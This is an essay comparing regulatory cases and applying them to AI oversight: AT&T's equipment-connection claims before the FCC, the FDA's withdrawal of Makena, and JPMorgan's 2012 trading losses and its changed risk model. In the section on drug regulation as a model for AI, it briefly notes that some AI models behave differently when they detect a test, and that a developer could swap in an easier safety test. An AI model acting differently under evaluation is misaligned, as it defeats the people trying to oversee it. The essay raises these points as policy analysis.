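### The National Academy of Sciences panel

The Common Carrier Bureau needed someone other than AT&T to tell it whether these units were necessary. In 1969 it turned to the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the US government. Strassburg asked whether AT&T had to supply the signalling equipment and the connecting arrangements, what standards should apply to connected equipment, and who should administer them.

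The Academy's computer science board chose Lewis Billig of the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation, to chair the panel, and Billig nominated 14 other members. They included a vice president of Bell Telephone Laboratories and an assistant vice president of AT&T. Others came from Xerox, the computer maker Univac, the Penn Central railroad, research institutes and the federal government. The panel's members had interests on both sides, unlike the independent experts the European Commission may appoint to evaluate AI models.

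The panel based its judgments on technical papers and briefings from many organisations, some of which did new research at its request. Billig wrote that these papers made up most of the existing literature on the subject. Before 1969, then, the FCC had very little literature it could use to check AT&T's claims.

The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) agreed with AT&T that uncontrolled connection would harm the network, and found that the tariff's signal limits had a sound technical basis. The panel examined four hazards: dangerous voltages, electrically unbalanced lines, excessive signal levels and faulty control signals.

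The panel disagreed that only AT&T could prevent harm to the network. AT&T's protective units would work, but so would published standards with enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance. The panel found no technical reason to expect either method to restrict innovation much, and left the choice to the FCC as an economic and social question.

The panel's most useful finding for the FCC was that engineers could specify the hazards, and the protection against them, clearly enough for people with "normal technical competencies" to act on. Much of AT&T's advantage had come from what its own engineers knew. If somebody could write that knowledge down as a list of limits, an outside manufacturer could design to it and a laboratory could check the result. AT&T and Bell Laboratories executives sat on the panel, which makes this finding more persuasive because it went against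 their employer's interest. The finding that uncontrolled connection was harmful calls for more caution because it served that interest, though computer makers and large telephone users also sat on the panel.

### Registration under Part 68

In June 1972 the FCC opened a formal proceeding, jointly with state regulators, on whether customers could connect their own equipment without AT&T's protective units. Many state regulators opposed allowing this because profits from equipment helped keep household telephone bills low, and customers who bought equipment elsewhere would reduce those profits.

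The state regulators' national association and 17 state commissions studied 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment, using data they had to request from AT&T. In April 1973 they reported that customers' equipment had clearly harmed the quality of telephone service. Five weeks later the FCC reviewed the data and found no "statistically meaningful differences" between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. Because AT&T's equipment also broke down, a count of faults in customers' equipment could not show that it was worse than AT&T's.

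The FCC adopted its registration programme in 1975 and 1976 as Part 68 of its rules. The procedures and technical specifications ran to 112 pages. A manufacturer registered each model once by showing that it met the specifications. Customers could then connect any unit of that model directly to the network. Most registered equipment used a standard plug and socket. Customers could still connect unregistered equipment through a protective device.

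The manufacturer still had to show that its model met limits published in advance, but it no longer had to prove the device harmless in every respect, against objections that AT&T could raise after seeing it. The FCC no longer had to hold a hearing for each device and decide whose engineers to believe.

The registration rules also covered new models of AT&T's own equipment. The FCC reasoned that if only some competitors had to register, the others could use the registration and complaint procedures against them. Because AT&T's equipment had to pass the same test, AT&T had a reason to object if the limits were stricter than safety required.

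Telephone equipment suited this kind of test because voltage and signal power can be measured where a telephone joins the line, and the same limits can apply to every type of telephone. The harm an AI model does depends much more on how people use it.

### How the courts treated registration

The telephone companies and state regulators challenged the FCC twice in the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In the first case, *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission*, the court ruled in 1976 that states could not restrict equipment that the FCC allowed. People used the same telephone for local and interstate calls, so a state ban would have defeated the federal policy.

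In the second case, *North Carolina Utilities Commission et al., Petitioners, v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), the Fourth Circuit upheld the registration programme itself by two votes to one. The judges disagreed about how the FCC was required to treat cost estimates from the companies it regulated.

The Bell System first estimated that registration would cost it $350 million. The FCC dismissed this figure as "unsupported either by affidavit or explanation" and noted that it came from a company that had consistently opposed registration. After the FCC simplified the programme and exempted most existing equipment, Bell reduced its estimate to $94 million for the first year. The FCC majority said the new figure was supported by an affidavit but little hard data. It also noted that the telephone companies had always maintained that rent for the protective units only covered their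 cost, so by their own account they would lose no net revenue if the units were eliminated.

Judge Widener, dissenting, thought the FCC had to assess the figures itself before committing telephone users to the expense. In his view, the $94 million estimate "stands unrefuted". The state regulators' association had also estimated that freer connection would cost consumers between $360 million and $740 million a year by 1980. The FCC had left such long-term effects to another proceeding.

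The majority in effect gave the Bell System the burden of producing evidence about its own costs. This was reasonable, because nobody else could itemise them. Widener's objection is stronger on household bills. The Bell System could not prove in advance how customers and competitors would behave, and the people who might pay more had no control over what evidence the company submitted.

The Supreme Court declined to hear either case, and by the end of 1977 registration could replace the protective units.

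### Whether AT&T's warnings had a basis

AT&T was right that badly designed equipment could harm the network. The Academy panel said so, and the FCC accepted it by writing 112 pages of rules and keeping protective units for unregistered equipment. If the FCC had struck down the 1957 tariff and let anything connect, it would have ignored a real hazard.

The evidence is weaker for AT&T's claim that it alone could provide the protection. *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co* (1981), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in the government's antitrust case, describes evidence that AT&T considered a certification programme in 1968 but chose protective units instead. According to that evidence, AT&T concluded over the next five years that some form of certification was feasible, but opposed it out of concern for its revenue and market position. It never found empirical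 support for its claim that the units were necessary to prevent actual harm. The court issued this provisional ruling after AT&T had cross-examined the government's witnesses but before it had presented its own evidence.

The absence of recorded harm also does not show whether the protective units were needed. From 1969 the tariff required a unit for most direct electrical connections, so the 1973 fault data came largely from a period when the units were in place. If customers' equipment caused no more trouble than AT&T's, the units may have been unnecessary or may have been preventing harm. A fair comparison would have needed a trial in which some customers connected certified equipment without the units. AT&T was the company best able to run such a trial, but it had a commercial reason not to.

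AT&T's warnings therefore justified technical limits and a way to enforce them, but not a ban on the Hush-A-Phone or the Carterfone. The Hush-A-Phone affected only the people on the call, and the examiner judged that the Carterfone caused no material harm. The warnings also did not justify letting AT&T choose the remedy, since it sold competing equipment. The FCC needed AT&T's knowledge of the hazards, but it took nine years after Carterfone to use that knowledge without also accepting AT&T's preferred solution.

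### An inquiry without a yardstick

The FCC had more difficulty judging AT&T's costs. In 1961 AT&T had introduced Telpak, a bulk discount on private lines, to stop large customers from building their own microwave systems. The FCC wanted to know whether the discounted price covered the cost of the service, or whether ordinary callers, who had no other long-distance company to use, were subsidising it. By 1967 it still had no standard for deciding this. In April 1968 it opened Docket 18128, which grew to cover almost all of AT&T's private-line prices.

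The FCC could demand cost data, and AT&T had to justify its prices. But most of the network served several services at once, so the cost of any one of them depended on the accounting method. Suppose a network costs $80 million a year to run for ordinary calls, and $100 million if it also carries private lines. The incremental cost of the private lines is $20 million. A "fully distributed" method also assigns them a share of the common costs. If it divides the whole $100 million by traffic, and private lines carry 40% of the traffic, their cost is $40 million. Another measure might give them a 25% share, or $25 million. If private lines earn $30 million a year, they cover their costs when those are calculated as $20 million or $25 million, but need a subsidy when they are calculated as $40 million.

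AT&T favoured incremental cost, which allowed lower prices where it faced competition. The record contained seven fully distributed cost methods. The FCC noted in 1969 that one early phase, later folded into the docket, had taken about 100 days of hearings and 12,000 pages of testimony. Hearings in the docket ended in August 1972, and the FCC issued its final decision in October 1976. It chose the seventh fully distributed method but conceded that no set of principles was perfect and that other methods were plausible.

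One argument for the FCC's choice of fully distributed costs was that it left AT&T less discretion. The Department of Justice had told the FCC in 1970 that incremental costs were "too difficult to determine objectively, accurately or promptly". Fully distributed costs involved somewhat arbitrary formulas, but a regulator could control them more easily. The department later changed its position and challenged the FCC's choice in court. The D.C. Circuit's *Aeronautical Radio, Inc., et al., Petitioners, v. Federal Communications Commission* (1981) upheld the choice as reasonable. Judge Wilkey dissented in part, because a minimum price based on fully distributed costs could stop AT&T from offering customers a lower price that still covered the extra cost of serving them.

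More staff might have helped the FCC form its own view of the figures sooner. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FCC's Common Carrier Bureau set up a section to monitor the industry's structure. In *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc.* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that the FCC, with its small staff and limited authority, could never have coped with the Bell System's monopoly power and "ever-changing strategies".

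The appeals court also found that the FCC had relied too heavily on AT&T's burden of proof. The FCC had declared several price increases unlawful, mainly because AT&T had supported them with incremental cost studies. But incremental costs are lower than fully distributed costs, so an increase needed to cover incremental costs would also be needed to cover fully distributed ones. For one service, AT&T had raised an installation charge from $20 to $50 and submitted evidence that the labour alone cost $250, but the FCC's order did not discuss that evidence. The court set the findings aside and told the FCC to reconsider the increases.

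## Withdrawing the drug Makena, 2019–2023

American drug law puts a heavier burden of proof on companies than the FCC put on AT&T. A company has the burden of persuasion, because it cannot sell a new drug until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective.

The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which must come from adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. The FDA has generally taken this to mean two successful trials, though it sometimes accepts one. Under the usual statistical test, a drug that does nothing has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two.

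The company runs the trials but must give the FDA each patient's results. The FDA's statisticians can then check the company's calculations and run analyses that the company did not. This removes much of the information gap that hampered the FCC. But the case of Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, suggests that the burden of proof and good data may not be enough to remove a product quickly once it is on sale.

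### When the FDA can refuse a hearing

To withdraw a drug, the FDA first sends the company a "notice of opportunity for a hearing", which states the grounds and invites the company to contest them. The company does not always get the hearing, a point the Supreme Court settled in a case about Lutrexin, a drug that Hynson, Westcott & Dunning sold for premature labour and other conditions.

Until 1962, companies had to show only that their drugs were safe. Congress then required them to show that the drugs were effective too, and applied this requirement to some 4,000 drugs already on the market. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up expert panels, which assessed about 16,500 claims that companies had made for these drugs and found that 70% lacked substantial evidence.

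The FDA could not hold a hearing on every such drug, so it published detailed requirements for an adequate trial and required any company that wanted a hearing to submit an analysis of the studies it would rely on. If none of those studies met the requirements on its face, the FDA could withdraw the drug without a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this procedure in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973) because a company with no qualifying evidence could not win at a hearing.

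Hynson still got its hearing. It first submitted a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter, and later added more data. A majority of the justices thought this justified a hearing, though they disagreed about whether the evidence was adequate. The company therefore has a burden of production before the hearing and a burden of persuasion at it.

The FDA's power to refuse a hearing depends on how precise its requirements are. In *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*, an appeals court later read *Hynson* as forbidding the agency to refuse a hearing when its rules are too vague to show, from the company's papers alone, that the company's evidence falls short.

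### Approval on one trial

Makena was a weekly injection of a synthetic hormone for women who were pregnant with one baby and had already had a spontaneous premature birth (before 37 weeks). Its first maker applied for approval in 2006, relying on Trial 002. Researchers at 19 American university centres had randomly assigned 463 women to the drug or a placebo, without the women or their doctors knowing which. Of the women on the drug, 37% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on the placebo.

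That placebo rate was surprisingly high. According to the FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022), the trial's designers had expected 37% of women on the placebo to give birth early, which turned out to be the rate among women on the drug. A single centre, the University of Alabama, also supplied 27% of the participants.

The trial also did not set out to test whether the babies were healthier. When the FDA asked for a count afterwards, 11.9% of babies in the drug group had died or had one of several serious complications, compared with 17.2% in the placebo group. The difference could have been due to chance. In 2006, the FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 5 that preventing births before 37 weeks was not an adequate substitute for measuring the babies' health.

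The FDA changed its mind after new research found that babies born between 34 and 37 weeks had more health problems than babies born at term. In February 2011 it gave Makena accelerated approval. This route lets companies sell drugs for serious conditions based on an intermediate result that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, but the company must run another trial to confirm that benefit.

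### The trial that failed

The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, had begun in 2009. It was also randomised and double-blind, and the FDA strongly influenced its design. Once Makena was on sale, American women became harder to recruit, because they could get the drug from a doctor without risking a placebo. The company therefore recruited in other countries, and 61% of the 1,708 participants came from Russia and Ukraine.

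AMAG, which then owned Makena, announced on 8 March 2019 that the PROLONG trial had failed on both of its main measures: births before 35 weeks, and death or serious illness among newborns.

| | Trial 002 | PROLONG |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1999–2002 | 2009–2018 |
| Women on drug / placebo | 310 / 153 | 1,130 / 578 |
| Births before 37 weeks, drug / placebo | 37% / 55% | 23% / 22% |
| Births before 35 weeks, drug / placebo | 21% / 31% | 11% / 12% |
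| Births before 32 weeks, drug / placebo | 12% / 20% | 5% / 5% |
| Newborns who died or were seriously ill, drug / placebo | 11.9% / 17.2% | 5.4% / 5.2% |

PROLONG was large enough to rule out a big benefit. Its data on births before 37 weeks were compatible with anything from a 12% reduction to a 28% increase. In Trial 002, the reduction had been 32%, with a range from 16% to 46%. The two ranges do not overlap, and the FDA's drug centre, which reviews new medicines, concluded that Trial 002 "could well be a false positive".

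### Forty-nine months on sale

Makena stayed on the market for just over four years after AMAG announced the result.

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| AMAG announces that PROLONG failed | 8 March 2019 | – |
| Outside advisers review the results | 29 October 2019 | 8 |
| The drug centre sends its notice | 5 October 2020 | 11 |
| The FDA grants a hearing | 18 August 2021 | 10 |
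| The hearing opens | 17 October 2022 | 14 |
| The FDA withdraws approval | 6 April 2023 | 6 |

The company did little to cause the delay. It requested a hearing nine days after the notice and asked for an extra 30 days to submit its data. The FDA took 19 months to send the notice and another ten to grant the hearing. Preparations then lasted more than a year and included disputes over document requests and the recruitment of new panel members (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*).

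The company still benefited from the delay. Suppose a product earns $5 million a month and contesting its withdrawal costs $10 million. If the process takes 30 months, as it did here from notice to decision, the company earns $150 million in that time, so contesting the withdrawal is worthwhile even if the company is certain to lose. If the product were still awaiting approval, the same delay would cost the company $150 million in earnings.

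Use of the treatment had already fallen by 45% between PROLONG's publication and the FDA's withdrawal of Makena's approval, according to Covis Pharma, which bought AMAG after the notice. Fortune (2023) reported that Makena was the first drug approved on promising early data that the FDA had formally forced off the market. In earlier cases, the companies had withdrawn their drugs once the FDA made its intentions clear.

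American drug law allows the health secretary to suspend a drug's approval immediately, before the full hearing, if the drug is an imminent hazard to public health. This interim measure was of little use against Makena, because the main complaint was that nobody had shown the drug to work.

### The hearing

The hearing took place online over three days. Celia Witten, a senior official from the FDA's separate centre for biological products, presided. The drug centre and Covis appeared as opposing parties, and up to three representatives of each could question the other side's speakers. A panel of outside advisers with 15 voting members, most of them obstetricians, also asked questions and then voted. The FDA's Commissioner and Chief Scientist were to make the final decision. Janet Woodcock, the acting Commissioner in 2021, had stepped aside from the case because of her earlier involvement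 in the drug centre's work on Makena.

The drug centre gave two grounds for withdrawal, either of which was sufficient. The first was that PROLONG had failed to confirm a benefit to babies. Covis had conceded this in writing three months before the hearing, and the panel agreed by 15 votes to 0. But under the law the FDA "may" withdraw a drug on such grounds and does not have to, so Covis could still argue against withdrawal.

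The second ground was that the evidence as a whole no longer showed that Makena prevented premature births. Covis replied that PROLONG had enrolled women at lower risk. Black women, who have a higher rate of premature birth, made up 59% of participants in Trial 002 and 7% in PROLONG. Only 2% of the women in PROLONG had a short cervix, another risk factor. Covis also questioned how doctors in Russia and Ukraine had dated the women's earlier premature births, and argued that PROLONG had too few premature births to reveal a benefit.

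The drug centre accepted that the two groups of women differed, but a woman at higher risk does not necessarily respond better to a drug. It used the individual records to compare the drug's effect in Black women and others, in Americans and non-Americans, and in women with one or several earlier premature births. It found no group that benefited consistently in both trials. It also calculated that PROLONG had a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in births before 37 weeks, even with the low rate of such births in the placebo group.

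Covis then presented an analysis of 87 women in PROLONG, about 5% of the total, whom it considered high-risk. The analysis used a new measure, the time from joining the trial to giving birth, capped at 35 weeks of pregnancy. By this measure Makena seemed to help, and Covis said a similar group in Trial 002 had benefited too. Covis proposed restricting the drug to high-risk women while it ran another trial. The drug centre objected that the new measure counted stillbirths and miscarriages the same as live births. It also applied a related analysis by Covis to Trial 002 and did not get the same result.

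The detailed records were especially useful against an earlier version of the high-risk argument. In its reply to the notice, the company had defined a high-risk group partly by the rate of early birth among women on the placebo at each trial site. If the drug did nothing and the true rate were 22% everywhere, some sites would still have a higher placebo rate by chance. If the company kept only those sites, the placebo rate in its sample would be above 22% while the rate among women on the drug would still average 22%, so a useless drug would seem to work. The published averages for the whole trial would not have revealed this bias.

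The FDA's access to the data sometimes helped the company. AMAG had calculated that serious illness or death was 12% more common among newborns in the drug group. The FDA worked from the individual records and got 5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The panel voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show Makena to be effective. The member who abstained said one could not say the drug was ineffective either. Susan Ellenberg, a biostatistician, voted with the majority but thought the evidence was back at "square zero". The burden of persuasion matters most when the evidence is this inconclusive. If the FDA had had to prove that Makena did not work, several members of the majority might have voted the other way.

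### Whether to leave it on sale during another trial

Covis also argued that Makena was the only approved treatment for a condition that particularly affects Black women, and that pharmacies would make their own versions under weaker quality controls if the FDA withdrew it. The company cited two other drugs that the FDA had left on the market after their confirmatory trials failed. It also presented surveys suggesting that a new trial would be easier to run if Makena remained approved.

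The drug centre thought the opposite. Few American women would risk getting a placebo if they could get the drug from their doctors, and the panel's patient representative said that in their place she would "find a way to get it". A new trial would probably take at least ten years. One panel member disagreed with the centre, because patients might also be reluctant to join a trial of a drug the FDA had just withdrawn.

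Makena's approval had already weakened the evidence once, because it pushed PROLONG's recruitment abroad and the company then argued that a mostly foreign trial provided little evidence about American women. A company can benefit in this way without acting in bad faith, since selling a product early can make it harder to produce the evidence that would later justify withdrawing it.

The panel voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on sale during a new trial. Witten agreed and wrote that the decision should depend mainly on the drug's benefits and risks, not on which choice would make research easier. The known risks included blood clots and allergic reactions.

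Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey* reported that Covis offered in March 2023 to withdraw the drug, but asked for 21 weeks to wind down sales. A full course of treatment lasts about that long. The FDA refused because, without evidence of a benefit, it saw nothing to justify even a small risk, according to BioPharma Dive. Its decision to withdraw approval covered Makena and eight generic versions, and took effect the day it was issued.

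### Changes since 2022

Congress changed the rules in December 2022, too late to affect Makena. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before the drug receives accelerated approval. Congress also replaced the withdrawal hearing with a shorter process. The FDA must still give notice and reasons, offer the company a meeting, take public comments and allow a written appeal to an official who was not involved in proposing the withdrawal. It has to consult outside advisers only if the company asks and no advisory panel has already advised on the issue. Advisers had considered PROLONG in 2019, so under the new rules the FDA could probably have skipped the 2022 panel.

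The cancer drug Pepaxto was an early test of the new process. Its maker, Oncopeptides, appealed, and the head of the biologics centre made the decision, as Pink Sheet's *FDA One Step Closer To Makena Withdrawal* noted. The FDA withdrew Pepaxto in February 2024, about seven months after proposing to do so, compared with 30 months for Makena.

In August 2025 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FDA cannot refuse a hearing on an ordinary application when there is a genuine dispute about an important fact. The FDA had turned down Vanda Pharmaceuticals' application to market its sleep drug Hetlioz for jet lag without holding a hearing. Arnold & Porter's *The Demise of FDA’s Administrative Summary Judgment Standard* (2025) suggests that the ruling could lead to many more challenges, because the FDA has routinely refused requests for hearings. The ruling does not restore the longer hearing for drugs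 with accelerated approval.

The delay hurt Vanda because the company could not market the drug for jet lag while it waited. Its application had been pending for almost 2,000 days when a court ordered the FDA in 2024 to rule on it or hold a hearing, according to Fierce Pharma's *Vanda touts 'landmark' win over FDA in yearslong dispute*. When the law requires proof before sale, a slow regulator can keep a useful product from the public.

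### Drug regulation as a model for AI

Some people want to regulate AI like drugs, and some American bills would require approval before release. A developer would have to show that its model was safe and give the regulator the underlying test data. The Makena case strongly supports requiring the data. The FDA could answer the company's explanations because it had the individual records and a trial plan written before anyone knew the results.

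AI evaluations have rough equivalents of both. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A regulator could require the developer to register its test plan and submit every transcript. Researchers can also run controlled trials to find out, for example, whether a model helps people plan a cyberattack, by randomly assigning volunteers to attempt a simulated attack with or without the model.

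AI has no agreed measure of harm. A model's score on questions about dangerous chemistry is an intermediate result, as births before 37 weeks were for Makena. It may be a poor predictor of how many people would try to make a weapon with the model, or would succeed.

The worst harms from an AI model may also be very rare. In PROLONG, 22% of women on the placebo gave birth before 37 weeks, so 1,708 participants were enough to detect a large effect. To be 95% confident that a model gives seriously harmful help in fewer than one conversation in a million, a regulator would need about three million test conversations with no failures. Software can generate that many, but the result means little unless the conversations resemble those of real users, including users trying to get past the safeguards.

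Drug trials also depend on the product staying the same. The FDA rules at issue in Hynson required the tested drug to have a standard identity, strength, quality and purity. An AI developer can change a model or its filters overnight, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

Supporters of the drug model can reply that drug makers did not have good standards until the law demanded them. Hynson had offered a testimonial letter as evidence. Congress required well-controlled studies in 1962, and the FDA later defined those studies in detail. Even so, experts disagreed for years about the right measure for Makena. Supporters can also point out that PROLONG took nine years, whereas a developer can run many automated tests in days. A regulator could approve a specific version of a model and require new tests after any important change.

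This is a good answer to the claim that AI standards are impossible, but it does not help a regulator that has to act before standards exist. Under *American Cyanamid*'s reading of *Hynson*, the FDA cannot refuse a hearing when its rules are vague. An AI regulator in the same position would have to give a hearing to every developer that could produce an arguable test result, and would need enough staff to do so.

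The case is a warning against letting developers release a model first and confirm its safety later. Developers often replace their models within a year or two, so a process lasting 49 months could end after the model had left the market. Approval could instead expire on a fixed date unless the developer had produced the confirming evidence, so that delay would cost the developer money. The regulator would also need a deadline, or a safe model could lose its approval because officials were slow to read the results.

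Withdrawal may also come too late for models whose weights anyone can download. When the FDA withdrew Makena, it acknowledged that some of the drug was already in circulation. Those supplies would eventually run out or expire, but people who have downloaded a model can keep using and copying it. The developer would therefore have to prove such a model safe before releasing it.

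## JPMorgan's 2012 trading losses and the bank's own risk model

The FDA could check the claims for Makena because it had each patient's results. Bank supervisors usually have less evidence. They judge how much risk a bank's traders are taking largely from a figure that the bank calculates with its own model. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, changed one of these models, and the reported risk of its Chief Investment Office halved. The office went on to lose $6.2 billion that year on trades run from London.

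### Value at risk

Value at risk, or VaR, is an estimate of the most a set of investments could lose over a short period, excluding the worst outcomes. If a bank's one-day VaR at 95% confidence is $100 million, the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in 20.

A bank can calculate value at risk (VaR) by taking the price changes on each of the last 500 trading days, applying each day's changes to the investments it holds now, and ranking the 500 results. The 25th largest loss is roughly the 95% VaR. The size of the 24 larger losses does not affect the figure, so newer international standards use an average of the worst losses instead. The method also assumes that the coming days will resemble the past 500, and that the bank could sell its investments without moving the price.

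Supervisors use value-at-risk (VaR) models to help decide how much capital a bank needs to absorb losses. Since 1996, international standards have let banks use their own models for this purpose, with a supervisor's approval. A large bank has many thousands of positions that partly offset one another, and a formula simple enough to suit every bank would misstate the risk of many of them. The bank also needs a good model to run its own business, but it has reasons to prefer a low VaR, because capital is expensive and a high VaR can force traders to stop trading.

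One check, called backtesting, does not require the supervisor to understand the model. Under the 1996 standards, the bank counted the days on which it lost more than its VaR. At 99% confidence, there should be two or three such days in 250. Five or more could raise the bank's capital requirement, and ten or more raised it by a third. Backtesting takes about a year, so supervisors learn little from it about a new model. It also depends on the bank recording its daily losses correctly.

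### The new model

The Chief Investment Office invested deposits that JPMorgan had not lent out. One of its portfolios traded credit default swaps, which work much like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. JPMorgan had set up this portfolio in 2006 to protect itself against a downturn, but by late 2011 it wanted to shrink the portfolio because new rules would require the bank to hold a lot of capital against it.

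The traders proposed to reduce the capital requirement by adding trades. They would buy more protection against defaults by risky companies and pay for it by selling about five times as much protection on safer ones. They expected gains on one side to offset losses on the other. Achilles Macris, who ran the office's business outside North America, thought the plan was untested and complex, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2016) on his conduct. Senior management approved the plan on 3 February 2012. The portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March.

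The office had already exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million in January, and had pushed the whole bank over the bank-wide limit. JPMorgan raised the bank-wide limit temporarily, then moved the office to a new model at the end of the month. The office's VaR immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The trades were the same, but the office was now well within its limit, so its traders could add more.

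JPMorgan had been working on the new model since 2011 because its staff thought the old one overstated the risk. A task force of the bank's managers later found some evidence that pressure to end the breaches had rushed the internal reviewers, who may have missed flaws as a result. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and an employee had to copy data between them by hand.

One spreadsheet also contained a wrong formula. It divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, so each result was half what it should have been. The task force thought this had probably halved the model's estimate of how much prices moved, and so lowered the VaR. In May, JPMorgan went back to the old model and revised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from the published $67 million to $129 million.

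### How the bank recorded its losses

The portfolio lost money from the first days of January.

| Date in 2012 | Loss recorded since 1 January |
|---|---|
| 9 January | $31 million |
| 17 January | $42 million |
| 26 January | About $100 million |
| 10 April | About $610 million, before that day's trading |
| 29 April | More than $2 billion |
| End of the year | $6.2 billion |

The early loss figures were too low. Dealers in credit default swaps quote one price to buy and another to sell, and the office had normally valued its positions near the midpoint. As losses grew, the traders used prices closer to whichever end favoured them. A separate group at the bank checked these prices but allowed a margin of error on each, and the positions were so large that small differences added up to hundreds of millions of dollars. Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going* reports the Senate subcommittee's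 finding that managers pressed the traders to understate losses by some $660 million over several months.

JPMorgan's senior management ordered a review of the valuations before the bank reported its results on 10 May. The review missed the extent of the problem, partly because nobody passed on what the bank's internal auditors had found, according to the FCA's *JPMorgan Chase Bank N.A. fined £137,610,000 for serious failings*. The bank had to restate its results in July.

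These valuations also weakened backtesting as a check on the new model. If VaR is too low, losses should exceed it on an unusually high number of days. But if the bank also understates its losses, some of those days are not counted. A supervisor comparing losses with VaR would have been using two faulty figures, both from the bank.

### What the American supervisor received

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, had about 65 examiners stationed at JPMorgan. It received reports showing that the Chief Investment Office had breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Mother Jones reported that OCC officials told a Senate hearing they had concentrated on parts of the bank they considered riskier.

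The subcommittee found that JPMorgan never told the OCC that the portfolio had grown from about $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011. From January 2012 the bank omitted important figures on the office's performance from its standard reports, and it sent a basic report on the office late. The OCC did not notice the gap and asked for the missing reports only in April, after newspapers had written about the trades. At first it accepted the bank's general assurances. JPMorgan has said that its senior managers acted in good faith and did not intend to mislead anyone.

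The OCC also failed to ask why the office's VaR had halved. An official agreed at the hearing that the new measure should have been a "red flag". The OCC could have seen this without special knowledge of the model. An unchanged portfolio cannot become half as risky overnight, so either the old figure or the new one had to be wrong.

A supervisor could require a bank to run its old and new risk models together for several months and report both results. The same rule would suit an AI developer that replaces one of its own safety tests, since a better score may only mean that the new test is easier. But the rule would not have exposed the problem with the traders' valuations, because finding it required comparing them with prices from outside the bank.

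### What the bank told the British regulator

The Financial Services Authority, which became the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in April 2013, supervised the office in London. In November 2010 it had written to JPMorgan asking to be told about any significant growth in the office's portfolios in its region, any significant change in risk limits, and any material change of strategy. All three had happened by March 2012.

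Macris and colleagues met the regulator on 28 March. They said the portfolio had lost $200 million and had been hard to rebalance, but was now balanced. According to the FCA, Macris did not mention that the portfolio had breached a risk limit, that the traders had orders to stop most trading, or that he had begun daily meetings to deal with the problem.

JPMorgan arranged a call with the regulator on 10 April, after the press reported that a trader nicknamed the "London Whale" was disrupting the market. Someone on the call said that the portfolio's VaR had fallen from $115 million in early 2009 to $58 million, partly because some of its positions acted as a hedge. Macris knew that the change of model explained most of the fall but did not correct the statement. The regulator therefore heard a faulty model's output presented as evidence that the bank had reduced its risk.

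In September 2013 the FCA fined JPMorgan £137.6 million (about $220 million) for failures of skill, risk management and market conduct, and for breaching Principle 11. That principle requires firms to be open and cooperative and to tell the regulator anything it would reasonably expect to know. The FCA concluded that the bank had "concealed the extent of the losses". Three American regulators imposed a further $700 million in penalties. The Federal Reserve's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. to pay $200 million* (2013) also cites the bank's failure to tell its own board and the Federal Reserve about weaknesses that managers had identified.

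Principle 11 helps a regulator that does not know what to ask, because its general duty of openness obliges the firm to work out what the regulator would want to know. The regulator can punish the firm for guessing too narrowly. But it usually discovers a breach only after the harm has become public, as it did here.

### From warning notice to tribunal

When a firm contests a proposed FCA penalty, the case goes to the Regulatory Decisions Committee, whose members took no part in the investigation. If the committee agrees there is a case, the FCA sends a warning notice, its equivalent of Ofcom's provisional notice. The firm has at least 14 days to make representations. It can normally see the evidence the FCA relied on and material that might undermine the FCA's case, which is more than Ofcom usually provides.

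The committee then either drops the case or issues a decision notice, and the firm has 28 days to take the matter to the Upper Tribunal. On a penalty, the tribunal considers the case afresh and can hear evidence that the committee never saw. When the firm holds the evidence, this gives the FCA a second chance to prove facts that emerged late, but the firm can also save its best documents for the tribunal. An appeal against Ofcom under the Online Safety Act is much narrower.

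JPMorgan used none of these procedures. It settled early instead, which reduced its fine by 30%, or about £59 million. In a settlement, senior FCA officials approve the terms instead of the committee, and the FCA and the firm usually discuss the wording of the notice. The FCA doesn't have to prove its case from the firm's own records, so the firm avoids having them examined in public.

### Macris and the people a notice describes

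A settlement can affect people who took no part in it. Section 393 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gives them some protection. If a warning or decision notice identifies someone other than the firm and is prejudicial to them, the FCA must normally send them a copy and let them make representations. They can also go to the tribunal.

The FCA's notices to JPMorgan criticised "CIO London management" without naming anyone. Macris had not received a copy and had no chance to reply. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FML Timeline*, he went to the Upper Tribunal on 14 October 2013, less than a month after the fine. He argued that people in the market would know the phrase meant him.

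The tribunal agreed in 2014. Corporate Law and Governance (2014) quotes Judge Timothy Herrington's view that section 393 exists to let people answer criticisms "before they are published". The Court of Appeal also found for Macris. It asked whether people who knew him, or who worked in his part of the industry, could reasonably have recognised him from the notice.

The Supreme Court reversed these rulings in 2017 by four votes to one. The UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2017) explains that, under the court's test, a notice identifies a person only if it uses their name or an equivalent such as a job title. The notice itself must make clear that the title could apply to only one person. Readers may then use public information to find out who held the post, but not to add to what the notice says. "CIO London management" could have referred to several people, so Macris had no right to reply.

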